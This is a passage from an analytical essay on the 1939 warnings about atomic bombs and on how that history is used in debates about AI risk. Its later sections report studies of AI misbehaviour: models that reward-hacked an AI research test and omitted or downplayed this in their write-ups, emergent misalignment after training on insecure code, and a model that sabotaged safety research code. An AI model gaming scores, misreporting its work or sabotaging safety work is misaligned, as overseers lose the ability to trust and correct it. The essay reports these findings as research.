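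Accounts differ about what happened to the money. Badash and colleagues say that the Navy offered $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution, which declined it for internal reasons but agreed to do the work. Amdur (2014), in *USS Nautilus and the U.S. Navy Get Underway on Nuclear Power*, says that Gunn asked for $1,500 and the Navy approved it. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, mentions no money and says the only outcome was that the Navy asked to be kept informed. These accounts are compatible if the Navy approved the sum for its own laboratory, which then offered it to the Carnegie Institution. Fermi and Szilard received none of it. When Szilard asked Gunn for money that summer, Gunn replied that regulations left almost no way for the Navy to support such research.

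Fermi told the Navy officers to wait, and they put up a small sum and asked for news. Their response roughly followed his advice, though people sometimes tell this story as an example of officials ignoring a warning.

### Germany and Britain in April

Scientists in Germany and Britain had better evidence, because they could cite the French neutron count. A few days after it appeared, Wilhelm Hanle told physicists at Göttingen about a "uranium burner", a machine for producing energy. Georg Joos, his superior, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which controlled the universities. The ministry put Abraham Esau, the head of the national bureau of standards, in charge of a conference. The conference met on 29 April, a week after the French paper, and decided to secure the country's whole stock of uranium. Esau also stopped exports of uranium compounds and opened talks to get radium from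 mines in occupied Czechoslovakia.

Hanle and Joos had written about nuclear power, but on 24 April two physical chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the War Office about an explosive. Harteck had worked with Rutherford in 1934. The army gave the matter to Kurt Diebner, its expert on nuclear physics and ordnance. His superiors were sceptical, but by the summer he had an independent office for nuclear research in the Army Ordnance Department. Badash and colleagues note that when the war began, no other country's armed forces had an office that worked only on the military uses of fission.

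In Britain, the same paper led G. P. Thomson and Lawrence Bragg to alert the government. They thought an explosive unlikely but worth investigating. By 26 April, four days after the paper appeared, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the uranium they could from Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had the richest ore. The Belgian mining company had little in stock because it had recently shipped a large amount to America, but its president promised to report any unusual interest in uranium. Thomson and Mark Oliphant began experiments.

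The British government therefore acted almost as fast as the German one, even though it had been advised that a bomb was quite unlikely. Its first step was well chosen for such an uncertain danger. Buying uranium or watching who else bought it cost little, and would be useful even if the physicists later concluded that a bomb was impossible. But the effort slowed once the war began in September.

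Weart suggests that news of the French work may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences about uranium around this time.

### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

By July Fermi had left New York for the summer. Szilard, still in the city, calculated that uranium with graphite, a form of carbon, was a promising combination for a chain reaction, and he wanted to try it on a large scale at once. Fermi replied without enthusiasm. Pegram agreed that the matter seemed urgent but said that nothing useful could happen until the autumn. Szilard recalled that these two answers made him decide to approach the government without Columbia.

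Szilard and Wigner were most worried that Germany might buy the uranium in the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the queen of the Belgians, so they visited him on Long Island, where he was spending the summer. Einstein, who in 1934 had dismissed the practical use of atomic energy, had not heard of a chain reaction in uranium, but he quickly saw the implications when Szilard explained it. He preferred to write to a member of the Belgian government he knew rather than the queen, and Wigner insisted that they let the State Department see the letter first.

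Szilard felt uneasy about this plan and asked for advice. An acquaintance sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, who offered to take a letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt in person. Szilard wrote a short version and a long one because he did not know how much the president would read. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August.

In the passage of his letter to Roosevelt that Argonne National Laboratory quotes, Einstein expects that uranium may soon become "a new and important source of energy". He calls a chain reaction that produces a great deal of power probable, but a bomb only conceivable. He writes that one such bomb, carried by boat, "might very well destroy the whole port" where it exploded, but that bombs of this kind might be too heavy for an aeroplane. This is close to what physicists knew in the summer of 1939, when measurements supported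 a chain reaction fairly well but they could still only guess how large a bomb would have to be.

Einstein also asked for very little. He suggested that the president appoint someone to keep government departments informed, attend to the supply of uranium ore, and help the physicists find money from private donors and equipment from industry. He did not ask the government to pay for the research. The US Department of Energy's history on OSTI says that Einstein believed Germany was supporting such research and urged the American government to do the same, which makes the request sound larger than it was. Szilard later explained that he and his friends wanted the government's blessing so they could raise money from foundations.

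Sachs received Einstein's letter in mid-August and waited almost two months to deliver it. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and he wanted to see Roosevelt when the president was not wholly occupied with the war. Szilard, Wigner and Teller had agreed to give him two more weeks, and he got his meeting on 11 October. He read aloud from his own cover letter and went through Einstein's main points. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning.

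### The committee and its $6,000

Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one army and one naval officer. It met on 21 October with Szilard, Wigner, Teller and several others. Szilard had just asked the Union Carbide and Carbon Company to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite. The company's director of research had replied that he was a gambling man but could not gamble with the stockholders' money.

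Money came up at the committee by accident, when Teller passed on Tuve's opinion that nobody could usefully spend more than $15,000 on the research at that point. The army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much the physicists needed, and Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with some further experiments. Adamson then lectured them that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that in the end troops' morale won wars, not weapons. Wigner answered politely that if this was true, perhaps someone should cut the army's budget. Adamson told them they could have the money.

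The committee recommended buying four tons of graphite, and then fifty tons of uranium oxide if the first results were good. Five days after the meeting, Szilard told Briggs in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939) that a full test might need about 100 tons of graphite, and that nobody could yet forecast "with any degree of assurance" whether it would work. The $6,000 arrived in 1940. Szilard called it incredible that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and spring 1940. He had assumed it would be easy to interest people once he had shown them the neutrons.

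According to MIRI's summary, Grace accepts that Szilard and Einstein's warning to Roosevelt led to the committee, but concludes that the committee does not appear to be why the American programme later accelerated. Popular histories, by contrast, often treat Einstein's letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

Wellerstein told Grace that the committee's job was to fund experiments that would show whether reactors or bombs were feasible, not to build a bomb. By 1941 American officials thought a bomb was probably too difficult to justify the effort. Then British scientists sent their MAUD report, which was far more optimistic. Briggs did not share it with his colleagues, so Oliphant flew to America to find out what had happened to it. He and other supporters convinced several influential people, including Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's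 wartime research, who took over the work and expanded it. Ord gives a similar account and reports that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after it made a major commitment as in the three years before.

Wellerstein thinks that without Einstein's letter, another part of the government, perhaps the Naval Research Laboratory, would have set up a similar committee, and the bomb would have arrived at about the same time. He admits that this is speculation. The main evidence against him is that the $6,000 paid for the graphite Fermi used in 1940 to measure how much carbon absorbs neutrons, which helped make the first reactor possible. But the graphite cost so little that Columbia could probably have found the money elsewhere before long. The letter may have saved some months of work on reactors, but it did not persuade the government to build a bomb.

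### Public warnings, and which warnings were credible

Anyone who read newspapers or magazines in 1939 could have learned that a uranium bomb might be possible. Scientific American wrote in July that physicists might want to drop the subject but would realise that doing so would only leave it to "world conquerors". Auguste Piccard, a Swiss physicist famous for his balloon flights, called fission a "diabolical discovery" and hoped that a fast chain reaction would prove impossible.

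The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow gave the bluntest public warning on the eve of the war, in Discovery, the British magazine he edited. He wrote that people had consistently exaggerated the power of new scientific weapons, but that "it would be difficult to exaggerate this". He did not believe anyone could be trusted with such a weapon, and he pointed out that aviation had already made life worse.

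The table applies the three conditions for a credible warning to the main cases of 1939.

| Warning | Harm named | Mechanism others could check | Reached someone able to act | Stage of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard to Joliot, 2 February | Bombs in the hands of certain governments | Yes, by looking for neutrons | Yes, Joliot could withhold his results | Third; fission was known, its neutrons were not |
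| Pegram and Fermi to the US Navy, March | An explosive a million times stronger than any known | Yes | Yes | Fourth, with early evidence for the fifth |
| Hanle and Joos, April | None, since they wrote about power | Yes | Yes | Fifth |
| Harteck and Groth, April | An explosive, which they offered to their own army | Yes | Yes | Fifth |
| Thomson and Bragg, April | An explosive, though an unlikely one | Yes | Yes | Fifth |
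| Einstein and Szilard to Roosevelt, August to October | A bomb that could destroy a port | Yes | Yes | Fifth, with a first estimate of size |
| Snow in Discovery, eve of the war | A weapon of gigantic power | Yes, in published papers | Only as part of the general public | Fifth |

Szilard's letter to Joliot was the first of these warnings to meet all three conditions, and he sent it before anyone had detected neutrons from fission. His 1934 patent had not met them because it named no reaction that other physicists could test. Five years later he could tell Joliot to look for neutrons from fission, and Joliot's group found them within weeks. The warning was credible, but Joliot did not agree to the secrecy Szilard wanted, partly because Szilard never sent a cable he had promised and partly because Fermi, who was far more influential, had written without mentioning secrecy.

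The approaches to the Navy and to Roosevelt were credible, and they led to $1,500 and $6,000 in funding, respectively. The officials had some reason to give so little, since Fermi had recommended waiting and Einstein had not asked for money. A government could have fully believed either warning and still concluded that a few thousand dollars was about right until somebody showed that a chain reaction worked.

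Harteck and Groth are harder to classify, because they told the German War Office about harm that Germany might inflict on others. They had read the same paper as Thomson and used it to alert their government to the same weapon. Snow wrote that any large laboratory could reach the same results, so there was no secret to keep and "no ethical problem" to discuss. Although he had warned his readers that nobody could be trusted with the bomb, he concluded that if it was physically possible, America had to build it before Germany did.

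## How the episode has been used in arguments about AI, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Rutherford and Szilard in reply to colleagues who thought dangerous AI was centuries away. Other writers on AI have since cited the 1930s, mostly to argue that leading experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible. They often get the history slightly wrong, and sometimes the mistake affects their argument.

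### Russell's gap of hours

Russell was joining a debate that Jaron Lanier, another computer scientist, had started in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*. Lanier compared the fear of superintelligent machines to a religion and thought it distracted people from a simpler danger, machines that can do physical harm. He argued that cheap killer drones would be just as deadly whether teenagers or an algorithm controlled them.

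*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) begins with Szilard's memory of a night in March 1939 when he felt that the world was "headed for grief". Russell then places Rutherford's "moonshine" speech and Szilard's idea of a chain reaction one day apart. He concludes that the gap between an expert's statement that something is impossible and the insight that makes it possible can sometimes be a matter of hours, rather than the centuries that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested.

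Russell thought people needed only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster, and he did not claim that the episode proved anything about AI. His argument did not depend on machines becoming conscious or evil. A capable machine chooses whatever actions best achieve the goal it is given. If that goal mentions only some of the variables that describe the world, the machine will often push the others to extreme values when doing so helps even slightly. For example, a machine told to maximise a factory's output may ruin a nearby river if the goal doesn't mention it. Almost any goal also gives the machine a reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. Russell wanted AI researchers to make safety part of their field's purpose, as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. He did not want to regulate basic research.

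In March, Szilard and Zinn found the neutrons that fission releases. Russell described their experiment as a demonstration of fission, but Frisch had already demonstrated fission in January. The "hours" are also doubtful, since Szilard may have had his idea in October. He knew of no substance that would work, and the first reactor was nine years away. Russell's comparison therefore shows how quickly someone can find a way round an expert's objection, but it gives little indication of how soon the technology will follow.

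### Grace's test of a success story

MIRI asked whether anyone who foresaw a dangerous technology early had managed to do any good. People had cited Szilard as an example, and in 2015 MIRI published a study by Katja Grace of whether the story was true and whether it held lessons for advanced AI.

The study was part of a larger project described in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). Some people had suggested that work on AI safety was likely to fail because it combined several unpromising features. The problem was new, the prediction was complicated, and leading scientists were not very concerned. The proposed remedies had few other uses, and people had to start at least fifteen years ahead, with little feedback on whether they were succeeding. Few successful efforts against earlier dangers had this combination of features. Grace and her colleagues wanted to know whether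 such efforts usually failed or whether people had seldom tried them, since only the first would be a reason for pessimism.

AI Impacts judged Szilard's secret patent a "reasonably good example" of an effort to address a risk well in advance. The patent came only eleven years before the bomb, but Szilard may well have expected a longer wait. The letter to Roosevelt is a weaker example because it came only six years before the bomb.

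Grace found that Szilard predicted a great deal correctly, but that his patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military in it. Grace also doubted that his later efforts made much difference. MIRI would have benefited from a success story, so its willingness to publish these discouraging conclusions makes them easier to trust.

AI Impacts listed four examples of early action, all concerning nuclear weapons. Three are Szilard's efforts, and the fourth is Wells's novel. Nobody can estimate from these examples how often early warnings succeed or fail.

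### Yudkowsky and the missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that AI researchers would never get a clear signal to begin safety work. Many of them thought this work could wait until the technology was closer. Yudkowsky used "artificial general intelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

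Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone responded, but only a tenth did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. He concluded that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem, because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected the signs of advanced AI to be more like smoke, which people can always argue about.

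Yudkowsky used Fermi to show that even the leading people in a field may not see what is coming. In 1939, he wrote, Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. The figure comes from Szilard's recollection that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent. Fermi gave that estimate in early February, before anyone had detected neutrons from fission, and he changed his mind as evidence came in. By July, according to Ord, he and Szilard had independently worked out that a reactor would work better with the uranium in layers than in a uniform mixture. Fermi was still unsure that summer, but he recognised that a chain reaction was possible.

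Yudkowsky also recalled Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admitted he had not kept the citation, so the remark should not count as evidence until someone finds the source.

Yudkowsky made a plainer mistake about Rutherford when he wrote that in 1933 Rutherford dismissed net energy from fission. Nobody discovered fission until December 1938. Yudkowsky suggested that physicists of the time felt unappreciated because splitting atoms was such slow work, and he thought AI researchers similarly judged the future by how hard their current tools were to use. But Rutherford based his view on a calculation, which was correct for protons. Yudkowsky's point about tools still holds, because physicists already had another tool, the neutron, that the calculation did not cover.

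His case against confident forecasts doesn't depend on either physicist. He cited a survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this an even chance within 44 years. Others answered a nearly equivalent question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave an even chance within 121 years. If the researchers had been using a real model of progress in AI, the wording would not have changed the forecast by 77 years.

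The atomic case supports Yudkowsky's argument that AI will have no "fire alarm", meaning a sign of danger that everyone accepts in time to act. The French neutron count of 1939 came close, since scientists in Germany and Britain contacted their governments within days of reading it. But Tizard and Lindemann still dismissed the bomb that summer, and Bohr continued to doubt that anyone could build one. Hiroshima was the first event that settled the question, and by then it was too late for a warning.

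### Ord's nearby land

Ord wrote the most careful of these comparisons. He called the making of the bomb "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warned against using it as a map. He hoped there would be less of an arms race over AI, since the world was not on the brink of total war in 2022 and AI is not a weapon. He added that companies or open academic groups might do the work that governments did in the 1940s, and that chance played such a large part in the bomb's history that events might go differently if repeated.

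Ord compared the disagreement between Szilard and Fermi about what it means to be conservative with one at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. AI researchers there thought it "conservative" to assume that progress would be no faster than they expected, while people worried about safety thought it "conservative" to assume that it might be. Each side could think the other reckless because they meant opposite things by the word.

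Ord drew a more practical lesson from wartime espionage. Some people had proposed building powerful AI first and working on safety just before it became dangerous. Ord replied that even with the security of Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, important ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. He argued that a leading group would have almost no time to spare, so it would have to work on safety from the start.

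Ord also concluded from Rutherford's example that strong dismissals by prominent experts are "much less evidence" than people might think. He added that Rutherford repeated the "moonshine" claim until he died in 1937. This account omits Rutherford's 1936 Watt lecture, in which he was still discouraging but told his audience what could prove him wrong.

### Recent uses, 2025 and 2026

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The early works often dealt with the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control it. More recent ones tend to draw on later decades, especially arms control treaties and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. Writers for the general public still prefer examples from the 1930s.

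The journalist Tom Chivers, writing in UnHerd in 2025, asked readers to imagine being an educated person in the early 1930s who hears Soddy say that atoms could power cities or destroy them, and Rutherford call this moonshine. Chivers argued that someone who can't judge the physics should be uncertain, and that anyone who is uncertain whether a technology could destroy the world should be a bit scared. He saw the same situation in AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called its godfathers, warn that it could kill everyone, while the third, Yann LeCun, calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". Chivers thought that people would most likely survive and that AI would mostly do good.

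Soddy and Rutherford disagreed less than Chivers suggested. Soddy correctly said in 1915 that nobody yet knew how to release the energy, and Rutherford's firmest argument, that protons would not do it, was also correct. Chivers's rule also makes fear too easy to justify. A reader who knew no physics would have been as scared of Aston's exploding oceans as of atomic bombs. Chivers could accept this, since being a bit scared does little harm, but the rule can't be used to decide which danger deserves money or laws.

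Later that year, the journalist Stephen Witt drew the opposite contrast in a New York Times guest essay, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (Witt, 2025). He wrote that after the discovery of fission, physicists "concluded within months that it could be used to build a bomb", whereas AI researchers had argued for a decade and still did not agree on the danger. He proposed to get past the disagreement by looking at tests of what AI systems can do.

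Physicists also disagreed in 1939. Most soon accepted that a chain reaction in uranium might be possible, but Fermi, Joliot and Bohr still thought a bomb unlikely. Expert disagreement is one of the closest resemblances between AI and fission, although Witt treated it as a difference.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a different error. It moves from Szilard's idea in 1933 straight to his approach to Rabi and to Fermi's reply of "Nuts!", as though Fermi were responding to the original idea. More than five years separate the two events, and fission was discovered in between. By Szilard's own account, Fermi was answering a request to keep the work secret. The shortened version makes it seem that Szilard's colleagues ignored a finished discovery for years.

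The ethicist Michael Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compared AI developers who warn about their own work with Manhattan Project scientists who feared the weapon they were making but felt powerless to limit its use. He wrote that Einstein and Szilard had urged Roosevelt to develop nuclear weapons before Germany did, to win the Second World War, and that their letter led to the Manhattan Project. But Einstein signed the letter a month before the war began, and he asked for much less than a weapons programme. Posner's comparison doesn't depend on the letter, but his account of it makes it easy to believe that one warning from scientists can persuade a government to act.

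Another essay, *Are you really in a race?*, treats Szilard's story as a cautionary tale. He and his colleagues believed they were racing Germany, but the Germans decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, and the essay argues that the American project mainly sped up a dangerous technology. Einstein said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." Ord defends the scientists because nobody in America knew what Germany had decided, and it was reasonable to fear a Germany with the only atomic bombs. He is right about what they could have known in 1939, but a government that believes today's warnings about AI may likewise decide to build the technology first.

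### One vindicated outsider

The most serious objection to these arguments concerns how people choose the example. Writers remember Szilard because he turned out to be right, and they have forgotten most of the people whose alarming ideas came to nothing. How much an expert's dismissal should lower anyone's confidence in an idea depends on a ratio:

share of workable ideas that experts dismiss ÷ share of unworkable ideas that experts dismiss.

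Suppose, for illustration, that experts dismiss 95 per cent of the ideas that will never work and half of those that will. A dismissal should then lower an idea's chance of working from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent. If experts dismiss only one workable idea in twenty, the chance should fall to 5 per cent. Rutherford's mistake, if he made one, is a single case of an expert dismissing a workable idea, and it is no evidence of how often experts dismiss unworkable ones.

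The bomb is also an extreme case. Grace, who looked for technologies in which more than a decade of progress came at once, told the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, that nuclear weapons stood almost alone. Ord reports that plutonium is about two million times as explosive, weight for weight, as the best explosive before it. (Measured by explosive power per dollar, he found no jump at all.)

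Ord admitted that his list of influential individuals favours people who turned out to matter, and he warned against relying on one case. He recommended studying other cases, such as radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome. But these all succeeded, so studying them would not show how often experts are right to dismiss a technology.

Russell has the best reply because he claimed only that a leading expert's denial doesn't settle a question, and one counterexample is enough to show that. Writers who use Rutherford to suggest that AI sceptics are probably mistaken need many more cases than anyone has collected.

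### Rutherford's words and Szilard's mistakes

Critics can also argue that Rutherford was not mistaken, because his statement, as the New York Times reported it, was true in 1933. Russell quoted the broader version from Nature, while Ord and Chivers used wording that dismisses power from "the transformation of the atoms" without limiting the claim to present methods.

Ord answers this when discussing the theory that Rutherford secretly feared atomic weapons. He argues that leading scientists gave the public poor guidance, whatever Rutherford believed. This holds for the qualified version too, since few newspaper readers would have noticed the qualification. Writers who want an expert who was clearly wrong could use Einstein, who said in 1934 that he was nearly sure atomic energy would never be practical. They probably prefer Rutherford because of the dramatic coincidence of dates.

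Szilard's patent relied on beryllium and on heavy neutrons that could not have sustained a chain reaction, so his colleagues were right to doubt it. If he was right about the bomb partly by luck, he is a poor model for people who warn about AI today.

Szilard's defenders can reply that he had the general idea right and only the material wrong. Such a reply could excuse almost any vague prophecy, but Szilard had also said that the right material must release more neutrons than it absorbed, which let him see at once what fission meant. It is fair to apply the same standard to AI, where the early warnings may also have been wrong in some details. Chivers notes that the systems of 2025 work very differently from the relentlessly goal-driven machines that he and others had pictured a decade earlier. Russell had also expected a different kind of machine, but his warning would still deserve credit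 if someone could check whether the new systems do what he feared.

### Harm that nobody intends

A bomb is dangerous when it works as its makers intend, and a government built the first atomic bomb on purpose. Russell and Yudkowsky fear that people will build AI for good reasons and lose control of it. The two dangers call for different remedies. Keeping results from Germany made sense because Germany might choose to build a bomb, but secrecy does not stop an AI from doing something its makers did not intend. The difference also makes Szilard's success weaker evidence for Russell's warning. Szilard had to predict that somebody would want a powerful explosive, which was easy in the 1930s, but Russell has to predict a failure that every developer would want to avoid.

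The objection does not apply to people who use AI to cause harm deliberately. Bengio told Witt that he worried about an AI designing a lethal disease, and someone could order that on purpose. For loss of control, though, it is largely correct, and the years before 1939 offer little help. The accidental catastrophes that scientists imagined then, such as Aston's exploding oceans and Joliot's spreading transmutations, never happened. (Nobody would be here to write about them if they had, so this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.)

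A better precedent comes from 1942, when Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a reaction that spread through the air or the oceans and burned the whole planet. Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, and the physicists calculated that it could not happen. Ord credits them for checking but points out that secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the work, and that the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb. He thinks a separate team should have looked for the strongest reasons to stop.

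Ord supports this with a later mistake. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to produce an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT, but it was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on the yield calculation than on the earlier one about the atmosphere, and knew more physics by then. This kind of mistake resembles the worry about AI much more closely than Szilard's story does, because the developers were skilled and had good intentions, and a single wrong assumption could still have led to disaster.

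### All-or-nothing thinking

Nuclear comparisons may also encourage people to imagine only two outcomes, safety or extinction. In 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In response, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay *Today's AI Threat* argues that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race, and that it draws attention away from disruption AI is already causing, such as disinformation and political polarization. The essay proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, in which smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any explosion, through a chain of effects that is hard to predict.

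This is a strong objection to comparing AI with a nuclear attack. It is weaker against comparisons with the 1930s, when the physicists who handled the danger best did not think in extremes. Thomson and Bragg considered a bomb unlikely and still persuaded the British government to look into uranium supplies. Nuclear winter also makes the early warnings look less complete than their admirers suggest. Szilard and Einstein correctly feared that one bomb could destroy a port, but neither foresaw that smoke from many burning cities might starve people in countries no bomb had touched.

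Hatz gives a more general answer to critics who object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. She accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful because of them. Working out why nuclear inspections would fail for software can teach us about controlling AI, for example that computer chips may be easier to track than programs. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support the more common argument that because Szilard was right about the bomb, the people who warn about AI are probably right too.

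## How the evidence for AI risk compares with the evidence of 1934 and 1939

Szilard was right about the bomb, but whether people who warn about AI today are right depends on their own evidence. Their gravest warning, that people will permanently lose control of AI systems, depends on three claims: that AI will become capable enough to take control, that training can give it aims nobody intended, and that a system with such aims could do lasting harm.

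All three claims have to be true. To use invented numbers, someone might give the first a probability of 80 per cent, the second 50 per cent if the first is true, and the third 25 per cent if both are. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or ten per cent. Fermi also estimated the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent, and Rabi thought that was too high to ignore.

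The six stages have to be adapted for AI, because aims do not multiply the way neutrons do. At the third stage, someone has described how an effect could happen. At the fourth, someone has shown the effect in a real system. At the fifth, measurements suggest that it would grow or persist outside the experiment. The sixth still covers estimates of scale and time.

### Whether AI will become capable enough

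In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than people can, which would then design even better ones. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains the modern version, in which more capable AI can do more AI research and that research can produce more capable AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement if it runs without any human help. AISI adds that nobody knows how far or how fast this will go, and that progress could slow down or speed up.

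The loop needs AI that can do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) finished the work its researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

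Better models may explain only part of the rise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its researchers might have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Success also varied with the kind of work, with agents managing 79 per cent of the jobs that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

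These tasks are pieces of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tested two models on a whole project. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors to develop a new technique for improving a trained model. The results were compared with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's brought 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous count, and 15 per cent after Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training and left out gains from outside the rules.

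This was one project, and both companies have since released stronger models. The training data for some of those models probably included the published technique, but even they did not match its results, so AI seems to have difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with an index that combines many benchmarks.

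The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to show this. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

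Google DeepMind looked for the same effect and reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people stay involved.

A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists build its successors. AI could do a large share of that work without speeding up the whole process if each improvement now takes more work than the last. An interview is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment, so the October finding is the better guide to what was happening at Google DeepMind.

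### What a doubling would imply

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, argued that a doubling of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that AI improves through greater computing power as well as better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half, and only the methods have sped up. They must then improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

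½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that this and their labour matter about equally, in which case finding methods three times as fast takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Her range at this step was four to nine times. She then raised it to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas first and need more labour for each later one. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes a similar point with Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to a bomb. (Most of the project's money went on separating uranium.)

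Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelve times, and Cotra thought this matched her estimate surprisingly well. The match does not strongly support her estimate, because she had to assume several of her quantities and the staff were judging themselves. Meitner and Frisch were working from measured quantities when they got 200 MeV in two ways.

OpenAI's researchers valued their agents much less. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of the team to keep the agents. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7 (100 ÷ 60). The two companies may differ, and the question was hypothetical, but 1.7 is far below ten.

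The capability claim has therefore reached the fourth stage, since real systems do useful AI research. It has partly reached the fifth. One company's figures suggest that AI is speeding up its own development, but another company found no significant effect.

### Whether training produces aims nobody intended

Developers train a model by rewarding answers that score well, but bad answers can also score well. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that such models could learn to exploit flaws in the grading, and that this could end in an AI takeover.

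Epoch's test produced a clear example of such gaming. When the two models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described these runs in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye thought this was likely reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve, but they could not tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

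Two experiments from 2025 suggest that a model that learns to misbehave in one task may also misbehave in others, though cheating on a test is not in itself evidence of a goal beyond a good score. In one, *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

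Betley and colleagues also trained a copy on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure examples to use in a class. That copy did not turn hostile, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the change. The hostile model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from the company's training where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials.

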